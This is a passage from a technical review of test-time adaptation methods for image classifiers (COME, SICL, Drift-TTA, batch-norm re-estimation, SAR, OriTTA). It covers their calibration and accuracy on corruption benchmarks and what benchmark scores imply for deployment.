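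Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping $u$ near its original value limits confidence on each image. Their proof replaces $S$ with its logarithm at one step, which does not match their definition of $u$. With 1,000 classes, the bound they state is also practically 1 and so excludes nothing. A useful limit does follow from their definition if no score is negative. The other $K-1$ classes then contribute at least $K-1$ to $S$, so the largest class probability satisfies

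$$p_{\max}\le 1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,u$$

In the example, confidence can be at most 82%. With many classes, the limit is close to $1-u$. These limits are not guaranteed in general because real networks often produce negative scores.

The main experiments measured uncertainty with a false positive rate. This is the share of correct predictions that an operator would also flag when setting the confidence threshold to catch 95% of the wrong ones. Unlike ECE, it measures how well confidence separates right from wrong, but it does not show whether a confidence of 80% means 80% accuracy. The results for a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, with lower false positive rates being better, were:

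| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with COME | False positive rate | False positive rate with COME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 39.8% | – | 67.5% | – |
| Tent | 52.8% | 61.2% | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| EATA | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.1% | 63.8% |
| SAR | 54.2% | 64.2% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

Tent made the network more accurate but its confidence less useful for finding errors. COME reversed this decline, although an operator would still have to flag about two thirds of the correct predictions. Most of the accuracy gain came from controlling the length of the score vector. Adding only this control to Tent raised accuracy to 60.9%, while adding only the uncertain outcome left it at 52.7%.

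The evidence for networks with BN is weaker. With a ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise, COME raised Tent's accuracy from 52.5% to 55.0% but left the false positive rate at about 67.5%. In five tests that also included images from outside the ImageNet classes, COME lowered the rate by about four points on average.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the transformer to all 15 corruptions without resetting it between them. SAR collapsed, with an average accuracy of 30.4% and a false positive rate of 80.8%. Adding COME raised the accuracy to 65.1% and lowered the false positive rate to 65.7%. COME also improved accuracy on streams sorted by class and on mixed corruptions.

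### Style invariance as a measure of confidence

SICL (Style Invariance as a Correctness Likelihood), by Nam and colleagues, replaces the adapted network's confidence but keeps its predictions. It builds on the idea that a change in style should not alter a correct prediction. For each image, it makes 20 variants by adding random noise to the channel means and standard deviations in an early layer. The first estimate of confidence is $s$, the share of variants that keep the original prediction.

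A collapsed network might predict the same class for every variant, which would give a confidence of 100%. SICL therefore also distorts the normalized features, which represent content, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. If this share is $c$, the final confidence is

$$s\,(1-c)$$

If 18 of 20 style variants keep the prediction and 16 of 20 content variants change it, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But the correction would also lower the confidence for an easy image that the network still recognizes after the distortion.

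Nam and colleagues compared SICL with other ways to recalibrate adapted networks. MC Dropout averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and PseudoCal fits a temperature to blended images. The table gives ECE percentages for a ResNet-50 adapted with Tent. In the changing stream, corruptions arrive in runs of random length.

| Calibration method | CIFAR-10-C, one corruption | CIFAR-100-C, one corruption | CIFAR-10-C, changing | CIFAR-100-C, changing |
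|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted to clean images | 22.7 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 51.7 |
| MC Dropout | 16.3 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| PseudoCal | 9.4 | 7.4 | 17.1 | 21.2 |
| SICL | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

SICL's advantage was largest on the changing streams, where a single temperature could not suit every corruption. Across all networks, datasets and adaptation methods, it had the lowest error in 63 of 72 settings. It needs no gradients or training data, but it must run most of the network many times for each image.

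The comparison omits Tent's ECE without recalibration, so it does not show how much SICL improved on Tent's own confidence. Nam and colleagues also compute ECE separately for each batch and average the results, which can make even a perfectly calibrated network look miscalibrated. If a bin contains ten predictions with a confidence of 80%, chance alone makes its accuracy differ from 80% by almost ten points on average. Nam and colleagues' figures are therefore not comparable with those of Tan and colleagues.

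In the ImageNet-C results, ten of the 12 ECE values for temperature scaling are identical in the fixed and changing streams, although the corresponding accuracies differ. This looks like a copying error and is another reason to treat these results with caution.

### Drift-TTA and calibration without BN

*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, October 2026) shows that overconfidence is also a problem in networks without BN. The paper follows an image's internal representation from layer to layer. Its method, Drift-TTA, adds small trainable corrections to a frozen transformer and trains them before deployment to move the representations of corrupted images toward those of cleaner versions. An online variant then adjusts only the strength of each correction by minimizing the entropy of the current batch.

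They tested an ordinary vision transformer and CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text. For each corruption type, they trained the corrections on the other 14. The table gives ECE percentages at the highest severity for corrections trained with clean images as targets. The earlier methods are PEA for the vision transformer and BITTA for CLIP.

| Method | Transformer, CIFAR-100-C | Transformer, ImageNet-C | CLIP, CIFAR-100-C | CLIP, ImageNet-C |
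|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 10.1 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Earlier method | 18.0 | 33.4 | 14.7 | 18.0 |
| Drift-TTA, fixed strength | 8.5 | 17.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Drift-TTA, online | 8.1 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 12.9 |

Sabour and colleagues emphasize Drift-TTA's large improvements over PEA and BITTA, both of which were worse calibrated than the unadapted model in all four columns. Online Drift-TTA had a lower ECE than the unadapted model on CIFAR-100-C but a higher ECE on ImageNet-C. The online variant showed the same pattern when its corrections were trained without clean images, with an ECE on ImageNet-C of 14.7% for the transformer and 8.0% for CLIP.

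Minimizing entropy had mixed effects on expected calibration error (ECE). On ImageNet-C, it lowered the transformer's ECE from 17.8% to 13.0%, perhaps because the fixed corrections had left the model underconfident. It raised CLIP's ECE from 4.5% to 12.9%. This increase cannot come from errors accumulating over a long stream, because the online step changes only 24 numbers in CLIP and resets them after every batch.

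## What an adapted benchmark score says about deployment

Recomputing batch normalization statistics on the test images lowers a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2. Schneider and colleagues argue that the unadapted score is too pessimistic for many applications. But the adapted score comes from images sorted by corruption, and a real stream may not be sorted this way. Which score to expect in deployment depends on the stream, the network, the time available and how the operator chooses the method's settings.

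### The argument for adapted scores

Under the usual rules of ImageNet-C, each prediction may use only the image being classified, even if the network has already processed thousands of images with the same corruption. Schneider and colleagues call this the ad hoc scenario and object that it ignores information available to many systems. X-ray images from a different machine all differ from the training images in a similar way, and a car in a sandstorm films the same storm for many frames. If the network can adjust to such images without labels, a score measured without that adjustment is too low.

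One proposal is to report three scores, for batches of 1, 8 and all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity. With all 50,000, the normalization statistics are computed from every image before any is classified. That suits a hospital reprocessing an archive, but not a car, which has to classify images as they arrive. Batches of eight are closer to live use.

The paper says that benchmarks underestimate robustness in "many (but not all)" applications, but its conclusion recommends adapting BN statistics whenever a system is likely to receive images unlike its training data. The paper shows that suitable images are often available, which is not enough to support so broad a recommendation. Adaptation also needs a corruption that affects all the images in a similar way, an ordinary mix of classes, and a network whose source statistics no longer fit.

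The objection is partly right. Nobody has to foresee the corruption, because adaptation never uses its name or type. But neighboring images do have to share the same corruption, and shuffling the corruptions cut the accuracy gain from 11.5 points to 0.2. Relying on the ad hoc score also means assuming that earlier images carry no information about the next one, which is usually false for a fixed camera.

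### A factory camera, a hospital scanner and a photo server

A lighting change in a factory is close to the ideal case for adaptation. It affects every picture in much the same way, it lasts, and the camera soon takes enough pictures to estimate new statistics. But adaptation can still cause errors if the mix of classes differs from training. Suppose Burns and Steinhardt's one-feature classifier, with good parts centered on −2 and defective parts on +2, was trained on equal numbers of both, so that the mean was 0. If 99% of the parts on the line are good, the mean is −1.96. Adaptation shifts it back to 0, which puts the good parts almost on the decision boundary, and the system rejects about 48% of them.

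The factory could instead store source statistics from parts in their usual proportions. That works until a machine breaks and half the parts in a batch are defective. Matching the stored mean and variance then effectively moves the boundary from 0 to about 4.1, so about 98% of the defective parts pass inspection, compared with 2.3% without adaptation. It would be safer to photograph a fixed set of reference parts after each lighting change and compute the statistics from those, because the operator knows how many of them are defective.

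A hospital scanner also changes all its images in a similar way, but it produces them slowly. At 20 patients a day, scanning 32 patients takes more than a day and a half, and 32 slices from one patient are a poor substitute because they all show the same body. The mix of patients can also change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that real shifts often combine covariate and label shift, and Vianna and colleagues showed with liver images how much an unusual patient group can harm adaptation. A hospital could collect scans for a few weeks, check that the patients are typical, and then freeze the normalization statistics.

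A server that classifies photographs from many users receives plenty of images, but they have little in common, and a larger batch from more users contains more kinds of corruption. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on mixed ImageNet-C batches, re-estimating the normalization statistics gave worse results than leaving the model unadapted. The ad hoc score, measured without adaptation, is therefore the better guide for such a server. The operator could sort uploads by phone model or compression level before forming batches, which would bring conditions somewhat closer to those of the benchmark.

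### How often images are corrupted

A corruption benchmark contains only corrupted images, while most cameras work properly most of the time. Burns and Steinhardt's accuracies allow a rough calculation of when adaptation pays. On ImageNet, new statistics gained 8.8 points on corrupted images and lost 0.5 on clean ones. If a share $f$ of images is corrupted, the average change in points is

$$8.8f-0.5(1-f)$$

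This is positive when $f$ exceeds about 5%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 11.3 points and the loss was 2.0, so the threshold is about 15%. Both thresholds assume that each batch contains a single type of corruption and a normal class mix, and that the five severities are equally common. If most of the corruption is mild, the thresholds are higher.

An operator could also adapt only when the images have clearly changed. The distance between source and test statistics can show this without labels, and Schneider and colleagues also used it to estimate accuracy. When they fitted a line to the same corruption at its various severities, the estimate was off by one or two points on average, but when they fitted it to a different corruption of the same category, the estimate was off by about 5 to 15 points. For an unfamiliar corruption, the estimate can therefore be off by as much as adapting usually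 improves accuracy. An operator can still use the distance to detect a change in the images, although an unusual class mix would also increase it.

### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. It covers common corruptions as well as adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set three conditions for entries:

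- The output must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input.
- The prediction must be deterministic.
- The prediction must not involve an optimization loop.

RobustBench set these conditions because models that violate them often defeat standard adversarial attacks without becoming much more robust. The paper states that recent defenses based on test-time adaptation break the third condition, and it names a standardized evaluation of them as a possible extension. In May 2026, its project page still listed the same conditions.

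Tent takes gradient steps during prediction, so the third condition excludes it. It is less clear whether the conditions exclude test-batch normalization. It has no optimization loop, and the same batch always gives the same result. But Croce and colleagues define a classifier as a function of one image, and a network that uses test-batch statistics does not fit that definition. RobustBench also warns users, according to its release notes, if a model is not in evaluation mode, the setting in which BN layers use their source statistics. Prediction-time BN is usually implemented by leaving that mode.

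The reasons for the rules have little to do with corruption. On the corruption leaderboards nobody attacks the model, and the score is the average accuracy over corruption types and severities. A separate column for adapted models would therefore not weaken the tests, but it would need to list the batch size and how the images were grouped. Croce and colleagues caution that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, since these tests may not represent all realistic threats.

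### Predictions that depend on other people's images

When a model normalizes with test-batch statistics, the label it gives an image can depend on the other images in the batch. This makes errors hard to reproduce. If a doctor asks why the system flagged a scan, the hospital would need the whole batch to repeat the calculation. This dependence also creates a security problem on shared servers, because anyone who can submit an image can influence the predictions for other images in its batch, by accident or on purpose.

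Freezing the normalization statistics stops a prediction from depending on the other images in its batch, provided that the operator controls the images used to compute those statistics. Nado and colleagues found that freezing reduced accuracy only slightly while the corruption stayed the same. Separate batches for each customer would at least keep one customer's images from affecting another's predictions. With entropy minimization, an image can also affect later batches by changing the affine parameters.

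Adaptation also makes benchmark scores less certain, because predictions that share a batch are not independent. For a network with 50% accuracy, 50,000 independent predictions give a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Nado and colleagues conjecture that in the worst case the uncertainty depends on the number of batches instead of the number of images. With 100 batches of 500, the standard error could then reach five points, but only if all the predictions in a batch were right or wrong together, so the real figure should be far smaller. Nado and colleagues expect the effect to be modest when batches are small relative to the test set. But the score for adapting to all 50,000 images at once comes from a single batch per corruption and severity.

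### Choosing settings without labels

A researcher can try several learning rates on a benchmark and report the best, but an operator has no labels with which to compare them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, examined this problem with TTAB, a benchmark that covers eleven TTA methods. They ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise and varied the learning rate and the number of update steps per batch. A selection of the accuracies shows how the two interact:

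| Learning rate | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2% | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| 0.001 | 69.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| 0.005 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 0.01 | 66.7% | 38.5% | 30.5% |
| 0.05 | 26.7% | 16.9% | 19.4% |

The best learning rate for one step is disastrous for five. The lowest accuracy in the full grid was 59.2 points below the highest.

Even true labels do not fully solve the problem of choosing how many adaptation steps to take. Zhao and colleagues used each batch's true labels to choose the number of steps that gave the highest accuracy on that batch. The accuracy of SHOT, a method that makes individual predictions confident while keeping the predicted classes varied, rose over the first few batches and then fell quickly. The parameters that work best for one batch can be a bad starting point for the next.

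TTAB reports two kinds of score, both tuned with labels. For the first, it resets the model after every batch and picks the best number of adaptation steps. For the second, it keeps the updates and searches over combinations of learning rate and number of steps. Both scores estimate what a method could achieve with ideal settings, so an operator should expect lower performance in deployment.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024) compared ways to choose settings without test labels, using substitute measures of performance. These measures worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but only strategies that used a few labeled test images or the original training data worked consistently well. Only one adaptation method was robust to the choice of strategy, and it restored the original model at every step. Labeling a small sample is often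 practical for a fixed camera, and it would also show whether adaptation helps.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposes a stricter rule, that researchers choose all settings on the four held-out corruptions of ImageNet-C and keep them for other datasets. It also reports that very simple methods can match sophisticated ones after careful tuning. Recomputing the batch normalization statistics has an advantage here because it has no learning rate or number of steps to choose.

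### Better source networks and other kinds of shift

Zhao and colleagues also adapted many versions of a ResNet-26, saved at different points in training. Versions that did better on CIFAR-10-C before adaptation also did better afterwards. Training with strong augmentation, such as AugMix, raised accuracy on corrupted images but reduced the gain from adaptation. They call this an adverse effect on TTA, but the fully trained networks with strong augmentation still had the highest accuracy after adaptation, which is what an operator cares about. Strong augmentation also does not always reduce the gain much. On ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues found that adaptation lowered the AugMix model's mCE by 14.3 points, almost as much as the ordinary ResNet-50's.

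TTAB includes several shifts that corruption benchmarks leave out. PACS and OfficeHome contain the same kinds of object in different visual styles, such as photographs and drawings. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, and the score is the error on the group where the network does worst. The last row uses clean CIFAR-10 images in a stream with an extreme class mix. The error rates with ideal settings were:

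| Test set | Source statistics | New statistics | Tent, updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3% | 27.5% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.4% | 72.3% | 61.9% |
| PACS | 39.5% | 27.6% | 22.7% |
| OfficeHome | 39.2% | 39.6% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Waterbirds | 29.1% | 38.1% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, extreme class mix | 7.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% |

New statistics help on three of the seven test sets, and the gain on PACS is as large as on the corruption benchmarks. The method can therefore help with shifts other than artificial corruption, but it also makes the error ten times as large when the class mix changes, which could not be predicted from the CIFAR-10-C result alone. Zhao and colleagues attribute Tent's improvement on Waterbirds to their use of labels for tuning, which would be impractical in deployment.

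The corruptions in ImageNet-C are also simpler than real ones. ImageNet-3DCC uses depth estimates, so an effect can vary with the distance of each part of the scene. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* tested a ResNet-50 on both benchmarks at the highest severity. New statistics reduced the error on ImageNet-C from 82.0% to 68.5%, but on ImageNet-3DCC only from 73.9% to 72.1%. Blending them with the source statistics reduced the ImageNet-3DCC error to 70.5%, and Tent reduced it to 64.5%. The paper does not test why new statistics help so little on ImageNet-3DCC. A likely reason is that depth makes the corruption uneven within an image, which one mean and one variance per channel cannot undo. If so, a score on ImageNet-C overstates what an operator would gain in real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones.

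### Evaluation under time limits

Benchmarks normally wait until a method has finished with one batch before they supply the next. A camera does not wait. The main purpose of *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* was to measure what this costs. In its test, batches arrive as fast as the unadapted network can classify them. If a method takes $R$ times as long as that network, it can adapt only on every $C$th batch, where

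$$C=\lceil R\,\rceil$$

Tent needs about three times as long, so it adapts on one batch in three. A second copy of the network classifies the batches in between, using the most recent parameters. In a harsher version there is no second copy, and every batch that arrives while the method is busy gets random predictions. The error rates on ImageNet-C were:

| Method | Stream waits | Constant speed | Constant speed, one copy |
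|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| New statistics | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Blended statistics | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% | 87.0% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% | 92.6% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% | 89.7% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% | 85.3% |

When images arrive at a constant speed, Tent and SAR lose part of their advantage and swap ranks, while EATA stays first because it skips many updates. The paper's text says blended statistics outperform SAR in this test, but its table shows SAR ahead. SHOT improves slightly when it has to skip batches. Skipping batches also helped in a long stream with several corruptions, where methods that learned from every image adapted too closely to the early ones.

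The last column is weak evidence about adaptation itself. Random guessing among 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%, so a method that guesses on two batches out of three and has an error of 61.6% on the third averages about (99.9 + 99.9 + 61.6) / 3 = 87%, which is Tent's result. An operator with one processor would be more likely to adapt less often than to guess. Still, the comparison favors new statistics wherever there is no spare time, because they need no extra pass through the network.

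### Networks pretrained on very large collections

All the gains so far depend on source statistics that fit the test images badly. Training on more varied images can remove this problem before deployment. Schneider and colleagues compared versions of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, and found these mCE scores:

| Network | Training | Source statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
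| ResNeXt-101, smaller version | ImageNet | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, smaller version | 3.5 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, larger version | 3.5 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 38.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 |

Adaptation improved the smaller ImageNet-trained network by ten points, did not help the same architecture after Instagram pretraining, and made the larger network slightly worse. Replacing the source statistics with new ones had also harmed the Noisy Student network that Nado and colleagues tested. Their explanation, that the source statistics already allow for many kinds of corruption, may apply here too.

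By contrast, both networks trained with augmentation still gained a lot from adaptation, which affects the choice of network. Without adaptation, the larger Instagram network and the augmented ResNeXt-101 are almost equal. With adaptation, they are more than nine points apart, and the small augmented ResNet-50 matches the unadapted Instagram network. An operator facing a persistent corruption might therefore not need the larger network, but one with a mixed stream could not count on this.

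*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* reports that TTA can still improve robust networks trained on more data. This is consistent with the results above because the methods it studies update parameters and so can change more than a mean and a variance. The paper argues that researchers should test adaptation on the most robust model available, since practitioners would start from that one.

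### Networks without batch statistics

Vision transformers with layer normalization and convolutional networks with group normalization have no source statistics to replace, so adaptation must change their parameters, internal features or final predictions. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* found that updating only the affine parameters worked best for convolutional networks, while updating all parameters worked best for vision transformers.

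SAR, which Niu and colleagues introduced in 2023, updates affine parameters and aims at streams with single images, mixed corruptions or a changing class mix. It ignores images with high entropy, as EATA does, and then looks for parameters $\theta$ whose entropy stays low even after a small change $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} H(x;\theta+\epsilon)$$

SAR takes a small step that raises the entropy, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This should reduce the damage one misleading image can do. Computing the extra gradient helps explain why SAR lost so much when time was limited.

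In October 2026, Hwang and colleagues tested SAR and other methods on one image at a time, with one update per image. They also introduced OriTTA (Origin-recentered Test-Time Adaptation), which doesn't use batch statistics or an entropy objective. It relies on the final classifier staying fixed, which means the region of feature space for each class is known in advance.

Before deployment, OriTTA creates one artificial image per class by changing random pixels until the network assigns the image to that class. It then computes a central point $\omega$ and an ideal point $\mu_c$ for every class:

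$$\omega=\arg\min_z\ \sum_c\left(v_c\cdot z+\beta_c\right)^2+\lambda\,\|z-\bar z\|^2, \qquad \mu_c=\omega+s\,v_c$$

The vector $z$ is a feature vector, and $v_c$ is the direction in which the score of class $c$ rises fastest relative to the average score. The quantity $v_c\cdot z+\beta_c$ measures how far $z$ is from the points where the score of class $c$ equals the average. The center is therefore a point where the classifier is nearly undecided, close to the average feature $\bar z$ of the artificial images, and $s$ is a typical distance from the center to those images.

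During use, OriTTA works as follows:

1. It classifies the new image and checks whether its features lie in a cone around the direction of the predicted class and near the ideal point.
2. If so, it adjusts the affine parameters to bring the features closer to that direction, and also inward if they lie too far out.
3. Every 30 images, it pulls some stored images, one per class, toward their ideal points.
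4. If the network assigns more than a quarter of the stored images to one class, it restores the original parameters.

The table gives accuracies on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with images in random class order. ReCAP is the entropy-based method also used in the mixed-batch tests.

| Method | Group-normalized ResNet-50, reset for each corruption | Group-normalized ResNet-50, continuous | Transformer, reset for each corruption | Transformer, continuous |
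|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 1.3% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 27.3% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 12.7% | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 13.9% | 65.0% | 61.4% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 40.8% | 65.6% | 62.9% |

Jung and colleagues measured about 31% accuracy for both the transformer and the ResNet without adaptation. Every method improves on that for the transformer, even over all 15 corruptions in a row. On the ResNet, only OriTTA stays above 31% in this continuous test. A method's score on one architecture is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, even if neither uses BN.

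Averages over a few runs can also hide the risk of failure. Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test 100 times on the ResNet with different image orders. Accuracy fell below 5% in 33 runs with ReCAP and in 66 with DeYO, but in none with EATA, SAR or OriTTA. Someone who deploys a system gets one run, so these failure rates matter more than the average accuracy.

OriTTA's collapse check is useful on its own. In a continuous, class-ordered stream, SAR's built-in recovery restored the model about 9,000 times per run, often to a state that had already deteriorated, and SAR reached 21.6% accuracy. When SAR used OriTTA's check and returned to the original parameters, it needed three resets and reached 38.5%. EATA with RDumb's fixed reset schedule reached 28.6%.

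The geometric explanation fits some networks better than others. The cone widens with the number of classes, from 18 degrees between axis and edge for CIFAR-10 to about 74 degrees for the ResNet on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, none of the artificial images falls inside the cone of its own class. OriTTA still reached 73.4% on CIFAR-10-C with a BN network, compared with 56.5% for the same kind of network without adaptation. New statistics from batches of 200 images had given about 80%, so they remain the better option when a suitable batch is available. Hwang and colleagues tested only synthetic corruptions, one type at a time, and they name ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as natural shifts on which OriTTA remains to be tested.
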